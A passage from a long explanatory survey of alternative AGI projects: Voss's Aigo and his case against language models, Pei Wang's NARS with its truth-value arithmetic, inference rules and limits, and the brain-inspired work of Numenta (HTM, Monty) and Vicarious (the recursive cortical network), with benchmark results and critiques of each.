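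The same paper contains the only detailed benchmark result from Voss's projects. At the end of August 2023, the company gave three systems 419 simple statements, some of which changed earlier ones. For example, Tina wants a dog and a cat, then only a cat. The company then asked 737 questions. Aigo scored 88.89%, Anthropic's Claude 2 35.33%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 under 1%.

GPT-4's score mostly reflects the test's setup. That version could hold 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, which leaves fewer than 11 for each question and its answer, even before counting the statements. Claude 2 could hold 100,000, so this limit does not explain its result. Aigo may well have been better at tracking changing facts, which the company had built it to do, but its makers ran and scored the test. Neither of the two higher percentages equals a whole number of correct answers out of 737, so the scoring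 must have involved partial credit or a different total. In the same paper, Voss and Jovanović recommended that outsiders design such tests, because developers tend to test what their system can already do.

The paper openly acknowledged that Aigo had lost its low-level support for vectors and all its senses except text. Both had been central to Voss's theory of how concepts get their meaning. The roadmap also listed concept formation, the ability Voss considered most important, as a feature still to add, sixteen years after his 2007 list of future work had done the same. The paper's title therefore describes a plan for Aigo.

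### SmartAction and Aigo since 2024

On 10 July 2024 the customer-support company Capacity (2024) announced that it had bought SmartAction, as the firm now spelled its name. Speech Technology's *Capacity Acquires CereProc and SmartAction* reported that the price was not public. SmartAction had by then moved to Fort Worth, Texas, and was selling virtual agents to call centres. Capacity has since made it part of a larger platform for automating customer service.

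Later that year Voss put Aigo's commercial business on hold and returned to AGI. His team of 12 removed the handwritten rules and restored vision. About half the team are what he calls AI psychologists, who write lessons and tests for the system as if for a child, starting at a three-year-old's level. Voss reports that the system has reached roughly the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old, after less than ten person-years of work and without spending on cloud computing. The staff can retrain it from scratch in minutes or a few hours on a single computer, and they check each version against more than 20,000 lines of tests.

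This is closer to his original theory than anything he had sold. However, he has published no scores for it, and a program can handle many sentences that a four-year-old understands without having a four-year-old's ability to learn. An independent group could settle much of this by giving the system a few dozen tasks that its teachers had never seen.

Voss says his commercial versions have brought in more than $100 million in revenue, but in 2026 he was still looking for an investor. He wanted about 50 more people and expected to reach adult-level AGI within 18 to 24 months of hiring them. Years earlier, he had told Faggella that near-human AI might become commercially useful in 18 months or in three years.

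### Voss's case against large language models

Voss believes the leading AI companies are on the wrong path. His main objection is that a language model stops learning when its training ends. He called such models "read-only" in a 2024 interview on the podcast InTechnology. A model can use new information within a conversation, but its stored numbers stay the same. If developers train it further, it may forget some of what it knew. Voss said he would reconsider if somebody found a way to train a model in bulk and then keep updating it in real time.

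He also compares the models with children. A child learns to speak from a few million words and can recognise a giraffe after seeing one picture, while a language model needs trillions of words and enormous amounts of electricity. Voss thinks this shows that the models depend on stored statistics, whereas people form concepts. He gives the example of a method that placed "dog" closer to "cat" than to "puppy" because "dog" and "cat" appear together more often in text. Finally, he thinks the models lack metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) concluded that the models "fundamentally lack robust reasoning".

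The claim about reasoning has aged worst. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The example of the dog and the puppy is also weak because it comes from word2vec, an older method that gave each word one fixed vector, whereas a language model works out a new representation of each word from the surrounding text.

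The best reply to Voss's main objection comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in which a program enters an unfamiliar game-like environment with no written instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The organisation ARC Prize independently tested Astra, which scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. A model whose weights never changed therefore learned new tasks quickly, using only its working memory. This is close to what Voss proposed as the sign of an AGI.

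ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI, and part of Voss's argument still stands. What Astra learns in one of these environments does not become a permanent part of the model, whereas a good employee improves over months and years. Developers can save a model's notes for it to read later, but that may not be enough for a skill that is hard to put into words. Voss is also right about efficiency, though that point concerns the resources needed for training more than what the trained model can do. His design could still have an advantage in lasting, incremental learning, but after 25 years he has yet to show this in a test that somebody else designed.

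## NARS and reasoning with insufficient knowledge and resources

Pei Wang, like Voss, judges a machine by what it can learn, and he has worked on one design even longer. He began developing the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) at Peking University in the mid-1980s. According to Digital Futures' *Pei Wang*, he received his doctorate from Indiana University in 1995 and worked for several AI companies from 1996 to 2001. One of them was Goertzel's Webmind, which closed in 2001. He has taught at Temple University in Philadelphia ever since, in a non-tenure-track post. He had no investors to hurry him, but only a few students and volunteers helped with the programming.

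### Intelligence under a shortage

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) divides this insufficiency into three requirements. The system must be finite, so its processing speed and memory stay the same however much it has to do. It must work in real time, because a new task can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worth less. It must be open to any question or information that its language can express, including information that contradicts what it has stored.

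A household robot would face all three demands. It might detect smoke while planning dinner in a kitchen it has never seen, and it wouldn't have time to consider everything it knows about kitchens. Deep Blue met the first two demands to some extent, since it ran on a fixed machine and against a clock, but the only task anyone could give it was choosing a chess move.

The definition sets no minimum standard of success. A program could meet all three demands, learn very slowly, and still count as intelligent to some degree. In his 2006 development plan, *From NARS to a Thinking Machine*, Wang wrote that he wanted to minimise the system's theoretical assumptions rather than maximise its performance. This makes the theory unusually clear but hard to refute, because a poor result on any one task hardly counts against it.

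### Why Wang rejected standard logic and probability

Mathematical logic grew out of the study of proofs. A mathematician starts from axioms, and whatever follows from them stays true no matter what anyone learns later. Wang (2025), in *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, adds that this kind of logic does not account for the resources a proof requires, as long as the proof is finite.

Classical logic does not suit an open system that works in real time. Suppose a classical reasoner has the axiom that all swans are white and then meets a black one. It now holds a contradiction and can derive any statement from it. Wang called his logic "non-axiomatic" because it gives no statement about the world a fixed truth value.

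He also wanted confirming cases to count as evidence. *NARS as a Normative Model of Cognition* applies his logic to Wason's selection task, a well-known experiment. People see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and have to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only the E and the 7 can break the rule, so under classical logic people should turn over those two. Most choose the E and the 4. The 4 is a reasonable choice in NARS because it could provide a confirming example. By itself, this doesn't explain why so few people turn over the 7.

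Bayesian updating allows for uncertainty, but a full Bayesian reasoner must give every combination of possibilities a prior probability before it sees the evidence. For 30 yes-or-no statements, that means more than a billion prior probabilities, which the reasoner then adjusts with Bayes' theorem. An open system will also meet possibilities that were never on its list. Wang wrote a 2004 article against the approach, and in a note on it in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, he objects that Bayesianism "has no general rule to revise beliefs". Bayes' theorem shows how to use new evidence given certain background assumptions, but not how to replace those assumptions when they turn out to be wrong.

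A Bayesian could reply that practical programs avoid storing a billion numbers by assuming that most statements depend directly on only a few others, and approximating the rest. The full calculation is still useful as a standard, because programmers can carry it out for small cases and see how far off their approximation is. A Bayesian can also reserve some probability for explanations nobody has thought of yet.

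This reply addresses computational demands well but openness less well, because reserving some probability for unknown explanations gives no indication of what any of them would predict.

### Two numbers for every belief

The basic statement in NARS has the form S → P, which means S is a kind of P. For the statement "bird → swimmer", each bird that swims is positive evidence and each bird that does not is negative evidence. Properties count as well, so a feature that swimmers have and birds lack is also negative evidence.

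If w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence and w the total, the statement has a frequency f and a confidence c:

f = w⁺ / w

c = w / (w + k)

The constant k determines how quickly confidence grows, and is normally 1.

Suppose the system has evidence about four birds. The duck, the goose and the swan swim, and the robin does not. The statement "birds swim" then has a frequency of 3/4 = 0.75 and a confidence of 4/5 = 0.8. If the system adds the crow, which does not swim, the frequency falls to 3/5 = 0.6. The confidence rises to 5/6, or about 0.83, because it measures only how much evidence there is, whether for or against the statement.

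Confidence (c) also limits how far the frequency can move. After four cases, a fifth can bring the frequency down to 0.6 or up to 0.8, a range of 0.2, which is 1 − c. After 99 cases, the range is only 0.01.

To choose between actions, a program needs to compare beliefs that differ in both numbers. Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, uses a combined figure called expectation:

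expectation = c × (f − ½) + ½

For three swimmers out of four, this gives 0.7. With k = 1, the formula simplifies to (w⁺ + ½) / (w + 1), which is exactly what a Bayesian gets by starting from the Jeffreys prior, a standard prior for yes-or-no questions. So at least this part of NARS has a prior built into its arithmetic, although Hammer writes that the measure allows for small samples without assuming a prior probability distribution.

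### Strong and weak inference

The deduction rule combines M → P, with truth value (f₁, c₁), and S → M, with truth value (f₂, c₂), into S → P:

f = f₁ × f₂

c = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂

Take again the virtual dog that wants to know whether it can carry the objects Bob throws. Its first belief is that balls are small enough to carry, with truth value (0.9, 0.9). The second is that the objects Bob throws are balls, with truth value (0.8, 0.9). The conclusion is that the objects Bob throws are small enough:

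f = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

c = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.58

The confidence formula includes the frequencies because the argument works only for balls. If Bob never threw a ball, the two beliefs would give no information about what he did throw, so the confidence would be zero.

OpenCog's reasoner, PLN, gave 0.75 for the same case. It uses base rates, such as how common small objects are in general, to estimate how many of Bob's other objects the dog could carry. NARS stores no base rates. It uses only the inference through balls and assigns the result a lower confidence. It therefore needs no estimate of how common everything is, but it loses useful information when base rates are known. If almost every object in the dog's world were small, a sensible estimate would be well above 0.72.

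Goertzel reported in 2024 that when base rates are very uncertain, the product of the two numbers in a truth value is often similar in both systems. For deduction, he found an exact match with one version of PLN, but he used a different NARS formula from the one above. The formula above gives 0.42 for the dog example, compared with 0.58 for his simplified PLN, and the results are close only when the frequencies are near 1.

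Goertzel also suspected that NARS relies on hidden independence assumptions. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 does assume that Bob's balls are typical, and if he prefers large ones, NARS's answer is wrong for the same reason as PLN's.

NARS also makes two riskier kinds of inference. Wang, in *NARS*, gives an example of each, in which every premise has a truth value of (1.00, 0.90):

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
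|---|---|---|
| Deduction | robin → bird, bird → animal | robin → animal (1.00, 0.81) |
| Induction | swan → bird, swan → swimmer | bird → swimmer (1.00, 0.45) |
| Abduction | gull → swimmer, seabird → swimmer | gull → seabird (1.00, 0.45) |

Induction generalises from an example, and abduction guesses at an explanation. Both conclusions are weak because each rests on a single shared case. The swan counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 units of evidence, so the confidence is 0.81/1.81, or 0.45. Even if the premises were completely certain, the swan would count as at most one unit, and the confidence could not exceed ½.

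Pooling such guesses raises the system's confidence. Two swimming birds give a confidence of 0.62, and a third bird that can't swim changes the truth value to (0.67, 0.71). It takes six swimming birds to exceed the 0.81 confidence of a single deduction. If two guesses rest partly on the same evidence, NARS keeps the better one instead of pooling them, to avoid counting the same birds twice. NARS therefore learns from examples by reasoning and needs no separate learning method.

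### From beliefs to goals

The logic has nine layers, and the upper ones add if-then statements, time, actions and goals. In one example run by Wang and colleagues, the program is told that Michael sells a car and then gets rich. It derives the rule that anyone who sells a car gets rich, with a confidence of 0.31. Given the goal of being rich, it then derives the goal of selling a car. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that treating one event after another as cause and effect often leads to mistakes, which the system corrects when it receives examples of car sellers who stay poor.

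The same mechanism can also work well. *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026), a paper on a more readable programming language for NARS, describes an agent that sees food, grabs it and then has food. After two such experiences, the agent sees food again and receives the goal of having some. It grabs the food, although nobody gave it a rule for doing so.

NARS's theory of goals still has gaps. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a system that should avoid being hurt by a button. When a light is on, pressing the button leads to hurt with a frequency of 0.7. Over all situations, pressing it leads to no hurt with a frequency of 0.9. NARS programmers have usually expressed "avoid hurt" as the goal "not hurt". Since "not hurt" usually follows pressing, the system derives the goal of pressing the button. It may press even when the light is on, because 0.9 is greater than 0.7.

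Xu proposes a separate kind of statement for events that the system should avoid, and works through four very small cases to check that the new rules give sensible results. A more familiar remedy, from decision theory, is to compare how often hurt follows pressing with how often it follows doing nothing, a comparison the faulty derivation omits.

### Early answers, second thoughts and forgetting

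NARS has no fixed procedure for each type of problem. It groups its beliefs and tasks into concepts, so "robin → bird" belongs to both the robin concept and the bird concept. Every item has a priority, which reflects its quality, its past usefulness and its relevance to the present situation. The system then repeats a short cycle:

1. It selects a concept at random, with better odds for those of higher priority.
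2. It selects a task and a belief within that concept in the same way.
3. It applies the inference rules that fit them and stores some of the results as new tasks.
4. It adjusts the priorities.

NARS gives urgent tasks more cycles than unimportant ones. After two or three cycles, the dog could therefore answer that it can carry what Bob throws, with the truth value (0.72, 0.58). Later, it might come across memories of 20 actual throws, in 12 of which it managed to carry the object, and it would revise its answer to (0.6, 0.95). The calculation has no fixed end, so NARS gives the best answer it has found and may improve on it if the question keeps enough priority.

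This is a sensible way to deal with emergencies. It also makes the system hard to test, because the same question can get different answers depending on what else the system has been doing, and programmers can't exactly repeat a run that went wrong.

Forgetting is a more serious weakness. Each store has a fixed capacity, and when it is full, the system deletes the item with the lowest priority. A robot might detect a faint smell of gas in the morning, not use the fact all day, and delete it an hour before someone lights a match. Wang is right that any finite system must forget something, but that doesn't show that his priorities make it forget the right things. In 2025 he still listed the control mechanism among the main subjects of current development.

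Long arguments lose strength even if none of their premises is refuted. If the system combines five premises one at a time, each with a frequency and confidence of 0.9, the conclusion has a frequency of 0.59 and a confidence of 0.14. Its expectation is 0.51, barely above the 0.5 of a coin toss.

The result also depends on the order of the steps, which is partly random. Adding four such premises one at a time gives a confidence of 0.25, but joining the same premises in two pairs and then combining the pairs gives 0.28. For mathematics, Wang proposes letting NARS treat a set of axioms as certain within a limited area. This would stop the decline in confidence, but NARS would no longer be non-axiomatic in that area.

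Plans have a similar problem. Brady's agent can work out that it must pick up a key before it can unlock a door, but Brady cautions that such planning depends on the number of cycles, the priorities and the threshold for action, and that longer chains are not guaranteed to succeed.

### What the programs have done

OpenNARS, the main open-source version, implements most of Wang's design. Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse developed a faster version, OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), for tasks that require quick reactions. Wang describes the working examples as a proof of concept covering only simple cases.

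Hammer compared ONA with Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A basic Q-learner keeps a table that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. Hammer ran each program ten times per task, for 10,000 steps each time:

| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
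| Pong | Share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a "stop" action | Share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot in a grid | Food collected | 91 | 87 |

The only large difference is in the first version of Pong, where the bat keeps moving until the program stops it. The result of an action therefore depends on earlier actions as well as on the ball's position. The Q-learner never learned to use "stop", while ONA learned it in seven runs out of ten. Hammer concluded that ONA does better when the present situation does not contain everything that matters. This is reasonable, but the Q-learner would probably have done much better if its description of the situation had included the bat's direction.

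The robot result is not clear-cut, because Hammer's table shows ONA ahead, but he writes that Q-learning has a slight advantage at the end.

These were also very easy versions of the games. Neither program received the screen image. In Space Invaders, they received one of three messages giving the enemy's position as left, right or straight ahead. In 2015, DeepMind had published a neural network that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and score, and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. Hammer's experiments therefore show that a reasoning system can learn simple skills about as well as a basic reinforcement learner, but they provide little evidence about whether ONA could cope with larger problems.

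NARS did better in a test of memory. Eberding and Thórisson (2021) used the cart-pole task, in which a program moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They let several programs learn the task, changed it, and then changed it back. Only NARS regained roughly its original performance.

This is the kind of lasting, incremental learning that Voss wanted. It fits the design of NARS, which can keep an old rule in memory while it learns another. Hammer notes that ONA can't use raw numbers without preprocessing, and that in an earlier cart-pole comparison its input was in a different form from its competitors' input, which weakened the results.

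Cisco combined NARS with neural networks to detect unusual events in cities, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory included it in a system that warns drivers of collisions. Both projects also used other techniques, so they are not good evidence of what NARS can do alone.

### Pairing NARS with language models

NARS normally communicates in its own formal language, Narsese, and language models can translate ordinary English into it. An earlier program, NARS-GPT, used a language model for conversation and NARS for memory and reasoning. Hammer, who helped develop NARS-GPT, also wrote the first version of SingularityNET's OmegaClaw.

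Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, assembled 1,000 short reasoning problems, the hardest of which need six to nine steps. In each, a program has to classify a statement as true, false or uncertain. In one problem, the given facts are that Jasiah loves drawings and values creativity, and the statement is that Jasiah is not innovative. The facts neither prove nor disprove the statement, so the answer is "uncertain". Gabriel and Wang translated each problem into Narsese, gave it to ONA, and let ONA run for 20 cycles before asking the question.

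Gabriel and Wang kept only problems that ONA answered correctly, so its perfect score on the collection is no evidence of how well it reasons. The translation also changes some meanings. It would turn "every pet is a cat or a dog" into two rules, one that every pet is a cat and one that every pet is a dog. When they converted ONA's answers into the three labels, they counted any frequency of 0.5 or more as true and ignored the confidence. A statement with equal evidence on both sides would therefore count as true, although one of the logic's main purposes is to measure such uncertainty.

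Gabriel and Wang also trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, on the problems. It predicts the label directly from the English text without using NARS, and they published no accuracy figures for it. They recommend having a language model write Narsese and NARS do the reasoning, but this combination remains a plan.

Like Goertzel and Voss, they argue that language models reason unreliably, but this argument has become weak. A better reason to add NARS is that a person can check which premises it used to reach a conclusion and how much evidence each one had. This could be valuable in medicine or law if the translation from English is accurate.

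### A design that does not rewrite itself

In 2006 Wang reported that he had mostly finished the first three of four stages and expected to complete the last, on actions and goals, in a few years. Twenty years later, Xu's paradox about the button concerns that last stage. Wang made fewer bold forecasts than Goertzel or Voss, but his progress has also been much slower than he expected.

Pei Wang disagreed with the Singularity Institute about safety. He wrote that NARS was not an attempt to design a "friendly AI", because a new system would be ethically neutral and could acquire any beliefs and goals. People would have to educate it like a child and teach it to love human beings. Built-in laws would not be enough, since a system with limited knowledge can't foresee all the consequences of its actions.

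The comparison with a child is the weak point. Children are born with social instincts that help them respond to their parents, but Wang described NARS as a baby with "great potential, but little instinct". He also expected its tutors to influence its behaviour without fully controlling it.

Wang did not want NARS to redesign itself. The system can revise any belief about the world and can learn to influence its own attention, but its inference rules, language and basic method for allocating resources stay fixed. Wang thought that changing them might make the system more intelligent, but called this "usually a dangerous experiment" that could destroy its consistency. He left such changes to a separate process resembling evolution, in which researchers would create many versions of NARS, test them, and combine the best designs. Each version would need time to learn before anyone could judge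 it, so even if this process worked, it would probably be much slower than the recursive self-improvement Yudkowsky had in mind.

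## Numenta and Vicarious, two companies that modelled AI on the brain

While Pei Wang derived NARS from a definition of intelligence, Jeff Hawkins started from the human brain, the one system everyone already agreed was intelligent. He wanted to find out how the neocortex works and then program a computer to work the same way. The neocortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, which handles much of perception, language and planning.

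Hawkins could afford to try modelling AI on the brain. According to the Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins*, he founded Palm Computing in 1992, created the PalmPilot and later co-founded the smartphone maker Handspring. He returned to neuroscience in 2002, published his theory in the book *On Intelligence* in 2004, and started Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George in 2005.

### One circuit, repeated

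Hawkins built on an idea from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. The neocortex looks much the same everywhere, and Mountcastle proposed that it consists of many copies of one circuit, the cortical column. On this view, one patch of cortex handles vision and another handles touch because they receive different signals, not because they work differently. There is some good evidence for this. When blind people read Braille by touch, part of their visual cortex becomes active.

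Yudkowsky had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the brain, which he compared to a body with many specialised organs. If Hawkins was right, a small company had to understand only one circuit, which it could then copy thousands of times. Large language models have since given Hawkins's general idea some support, because they also stack many copies of a simple unit, and similar networks handle text, pictures and sound. But engineers arrived at that unit without copying the cortex, and they train it by backpropagation, which the brain probably doesn't use.

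As a graduate student at Stanford, George had turned Hawkins's theory into mathematics. In Numenta's first software, a hierarchy of nodes passed probabilities up and down, so that a guess about the whole picture could change the interpretation of a small part. He and Hawkins published a paper in 2009 that matched these calculations to the layers of the cortex. The next year George left to start Vicarious with D. Scott Phoenix. He kept the hierarchy and the probabilities there, while Numenta turned to a more detailed model of how neurons store sequences.

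### Hierarchical temporal memory

Numenta called its technology hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). The later version was mostly a memory for sequences, and its main experiments used a single level rather than a hierarchy. In *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (2015), Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins described a network of 2,048 columns with 32 cells each. These columns are much smaller than the ones in Mountcastle's proposal.

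Each input activates only 40 of the columns, about 2%. Two random patterns this sparse share fewer than one column on average, so they are unlikely to be confused, and the network can hold several predictions at once and still identify which of them came true.

A cell can be active, inactive or predictive. It becomes predictive when it detects a pattern of activity that has preceded its input in the past. If that input then arrives, the predictive cell fires first and silences the other cells in its column. If no cell in the column was predictive, all 32 cells fire.

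Suppose the network has to learn the sequences ABCD and XBCY. After C, the right prediction depends on a letter that appeared two steps earlier.

1. The network receives A for the first time. Nothing has predicted it, so every cell in A's 40 columns fires, 1,280 in all.
2. B is also a surprise. In each of B's columns, the network chooses one cell to represent "B after A" and connects it to cells that were active for A. It builds similar links from B to C and from C to D.
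3. The sequence XBCY activates the same columns for B and C. Over several repetitions, the network comes to use different cells in them, which represent "B after X" and the C that follows it.
4. From then on, A makes the "B after A" cells predictive. When B arrives, only those 40 cells fire. They predict their own version of C, which predicts D. If the sequence starts with X, the other cells fire and the network predicts Y.
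5. If B arrives with nothing before it, all the cells in its columns fire. The network then predicts both versions of C, and after C it expects either D or Y.

One letter could in principle have more than 10<sup>60</sup> representations, each for a different context, because there are 32 cells to choose from in each of 40 columns.

The network learns by changing its connections. Each connection has a strength between 0 and 1 and takes effect only above 0.5. A new one starts at 0.21 and gains 0.1 each time the network reinforces it, so it needs three reinforcements to take effect. A correct prediction strengthens the connections that produced it, and a failed one weakens them slightly. When an input activates columns that the network did not predict, a cell in each of them learns to recognise what came just before. The network therefore keeps learning as long as it runs, with no separate training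 period.

Cui and colleagues tested HTM on artificial sequences separated by random symbols. Only HTM and one version of LSTM, then the leading neural network for sequences, reached perfect accuracy. HTM saw each symbol once, while that LSTM went over its stored data many times. When the researchers swapped the endings of the sequences, HTM recovered much faster. It also lost no accuracy when they removed up to 30% of its cells.

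The researchers then used half-hourly counts of New York taxi passengers to predict demand two and a half hours ahead. HTM was about as accurate as LSTM. When they altered the data to shift passengers from weekday mornings to late evenings, HTM's error fell back within about two weeks, while LSTM's stayed high for much longer.

These were good results for a method that used the same settings throughout. But the competing LSTM had only 20 memory cells, and in 2016 Google put LSTM networks with thousands of them into its translation service. If a random symbol replaced one letter inside a sequence, HTM lost its record of how the sequence had begun, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. Numenta had tested HTM only on simple streams of numbers or symbols, and the researchers did not know whether it could handle speech or video.

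### Detecting anomalies

A system that constantly predicts its next input can also detect when something unusual happens. Ahmad and Purdy (2016), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*, measured surprise as the share of the active columns that HTM had failed to predict:

surprise = 1 − (predicted active columns / all active columns)

If HTM predicted 30 of the 40 columns, the surprise is 0.25. Raising an alarm at every high value would be useless on a noisy system, such as a website whose response times often jump. Numenta's detector therefore compares the average surprise over the last 10 readings with the usual level over several thousand. It raises an alarm only if the chance of such a high recent average would normally be about one in 100,000.

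If the usual surprise is 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over ten readings has to exceed about 0.53 to set off the alarm. One completely unexpected reading raises that average only to 0.19, but five raise it to 0.55.

Numenta built its own test for comparing detectors, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) describes its 58 files, which contain about 365,000 readings, including server loads, machine temperatures and mentions of companies on social media. A detector earns points for finding an anomaly early and loses them for false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that never raises an alarm scores 0.

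In Ahmad and Purdy's comparison, HTM scored 65.3, Twitter's detector 47.1, the online shop Etsy's 35.7, and random alarms 11.0. In one file of temperatures from a large industrial machine, only HTM detected a subtle change that came before a catastrophic failure, although each reading was still within the normal range.

Other programmers soon investigated what produced such scores. According to fxai's *Attempting the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark* (2016), the best result at that time needed only first-order memory, which predicts the next input from the current one alone. After learning ABCD and XBCY, such a memory cannot tell whether D or Y should follow C. HTM's ability to use earlier inputs, its most original feature, therefore contributed nothing to its best-known practical success.

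The benchmark had problems too. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) concluded that most of the individual examples in popular test collections from Numenta, Yahoo, NASA and others had at least one of four flaws, and thought many published comparisons might be unreliable. On a community scoreboard on GitHub, a plain threshold detector scores 50.8, slightly more than Twitter's detector. On Ecosyste.ms's copy of the official scoreboard, a newer method, ARTime, ranks first with 74.9, ahead of an improved HTM at about 70.

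HTM was still a useful detector. Ahmad and Purdy estimated that one powerful server could run about 5,000 models, each receiving a reading every five minutes. Numenta used the method in a product that monitored share prices and Twitter, though this was a narrow application for a theory of the whole neocortex.

### The Thousand Brains theory

HTM learned from whatever data it received, but a person can learn about an object by turning it over or looking behind it. From about 2017, Hawkins and his colleagues made movement central to their theory. The Thousand Brains theory proposes that each column of the cortex learns complete models of objects. In many other accounts of vision, low levels of the cortex detect edges, and only the top levels recognise a whole object, such as a cup.

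A column can do this because it tracks where its sensor is on the object, using an internal coordinate system that the theory calls a reference frame. Someone who runs a fingertip over a cup in the dark feels a curved wall, then a rim, then a handle, and remembers how far apart they are. Columns that receive signals from other fingers or from the eyes have their own models of the cup, and the columns vote on what the object is.

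Hawkins and his colleagues also think that people use reference frames for abstract subjects such as mathematics and politics. In *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), a paper on their plan for AI, they expect copies of one module to model objects in any sense and "at any level of abstraction". So far their software has worked only with physical objects.

### Monty

They named the software Monty, after Mountcastle. Its basic unit, the learning module, plays the part of a column and receives data from one small patch of an object. The module stores each object as a set of points with their locations, the slant and curvature of the surface there, and other features such as colour. It might recognise a red mug like this:

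1. The sensor detects a curved red surface. The module lists every place on every object it knows where it could be, and how the object would have to be turned. The wall of a mug, a soup can and a bowl are all possible.
2. The sensor moves a few centimetres. For each possibility, the module works out where the sensor would now be and what it should find there.
3. The sensor reaches a handle. The evidence for the mug rises, and the evidence for the can and the bowl falls.
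4. If two objects are still close, the module mentally lines up its models of them, finds the point where they differ most, and sends the sensor there.
5. The module gives its answer when one possibility is far enough ahead, or after 500 steps.

Monty should recognise a mug in a new colour, because a wrong colour only fails to support a hypothesis, whereas a surface with the wrong shape counts against it.

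In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator with 77 household objects. Monty first learned each object from 14 angles.

| Condition | Objects recognised | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar angles | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar angles, noisy sensor | 95.1% | 3° |
| New angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New angles, noisy sensor | 88.1% | 6° |
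| New angles, noisy sensor, every object the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last result is impressive because many of the objects have similar shapes. With more modules voting, Monty needed far fewer steps and remained about as accurate. Choosing the most informative movements made less difference in a test with a finger-like sensor, raising accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4%.

The researchers also compared Monty with vision transformers, neural networks that process a whole image at once. After one view of each object, Monty recognised about 50% of the objects from new angles, while a transformer trained from scratch recognised about 30%. A transformer first trained on 14 million other images was about as good as Monty at naming objects but much worse at judging their orientation.

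When the systems learned the objects one after another, the pre-trained transformer forgot earlier ones, while Monty, which adds new points to its memory without changing the old ones, lost very little. NARS showed the same advantage in the cart-pole test.

Leadholm and colleagues calculated that training Monty took 528 million times less computation than training the pre-trained transformer. Nearly all of that gap comes from pre-training on the 14 million images, from which the transformer learned to distinguish more than 21,000 categories. Engineers can reuse that training for many other tasks, so the ratio greatly exaggerates Monty's advantage for anyone who needs to recognize more than 77 objects.

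Monty also had help that a robot in a kitchen would lack. It saw one motionless object at a time, the simulator supplied exact distances, and during training the researchers gave it each object's name and orientation. The computation it needs to recognise an object grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows, so with 7,700 objects it would need about a hundred times as much. Leadholm and colleagues hoped to reduce this by letting objects share parts. They postponed work on moving objects, objects made of other objects, and actions that change the world.

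### Numenta and the Thousand Brains Project since 2025

In January 2025 Numenta turned the Thousand Brains Project into an independent nonprofit. It had seven full-time employees, and Viviane Clay became its executive director. Hawkins became a research adviser and joined its board while remaining on Numenta's. Numenta promised not to enforce its patents against anyone using the approach, and the code was already free for commercial use.

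Numenta, with 20 employees, kept the commercial business. Twenty years after Hawkins founded it to reverse-engineer the neocortex, its main product was software that runs ordinary neural networks, including language models, more cheaply on standard processors. The software uses the idea of sparse activity from HTM to skip unnecessary calculations in networks that other companies designed.

Hawkins said in the video *2025/12* that the nonprofit's goals for 2026 were to expand its community, build a platform and add capabilities. Some researchers have taken part. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) criticises Monty for discarding the order in which it senses things, although the theory treats order as fundamental. The omission is odd because the group had spent years on a memory for sequences. The proposed remedy, about 450 lines of code, would encode that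 order in the timing of signals.

*Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026) also extends Monty. It describes a newer feature that tries new hypotheses when the evidence for the best one stops growing, for example because someone has swapped the mug for a bowl. The project is therefore still active, but it is working on problems such as how to notice that an object has changed. Hawkins became a Fellow of the Computer History Museum in 2026 for his handheld computers.

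### Vicarious and the recursive cortical network

Vicarious also set out to build a general AI from principles of the brain, beginning with vision. Its best-known design was the recursive cortical network (RCN), a generative model. An RCN contains a description of how objects produce images, and it recognises an object by finding the description that best accounts for a given image.

The network models an object's contours separately from the colour and texture of its surfaces. Neighbouring patches of surface usually look alike unless a contour runs between them. Because the network models contours and surfaces separately, it can recognise a blue lemon by its outline even if it has seen only yellow ones.

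*The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of related research, lists features, pooling nodes and lateral connections as the three elements of the design. A feature combines smaller parts. For example, two slanted strokes and a crossbar make an "A", and each stroke consists of short pieces of line. A pooling node lets a piece shift slightly, so the "A" can be wider or more crooked than the example. Lateral connections make neighbouring pieces shift together.

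The lateral connections keep the pieces of a stroke from moving independently and breaking the line. Suppose a stroke has three pieces, and each can take any of five positions from left to right. That allows 125 combinations, most of them broken lines. If each piece must be within one position of the next, only 35 combinations remain, all of them fairly continuous.

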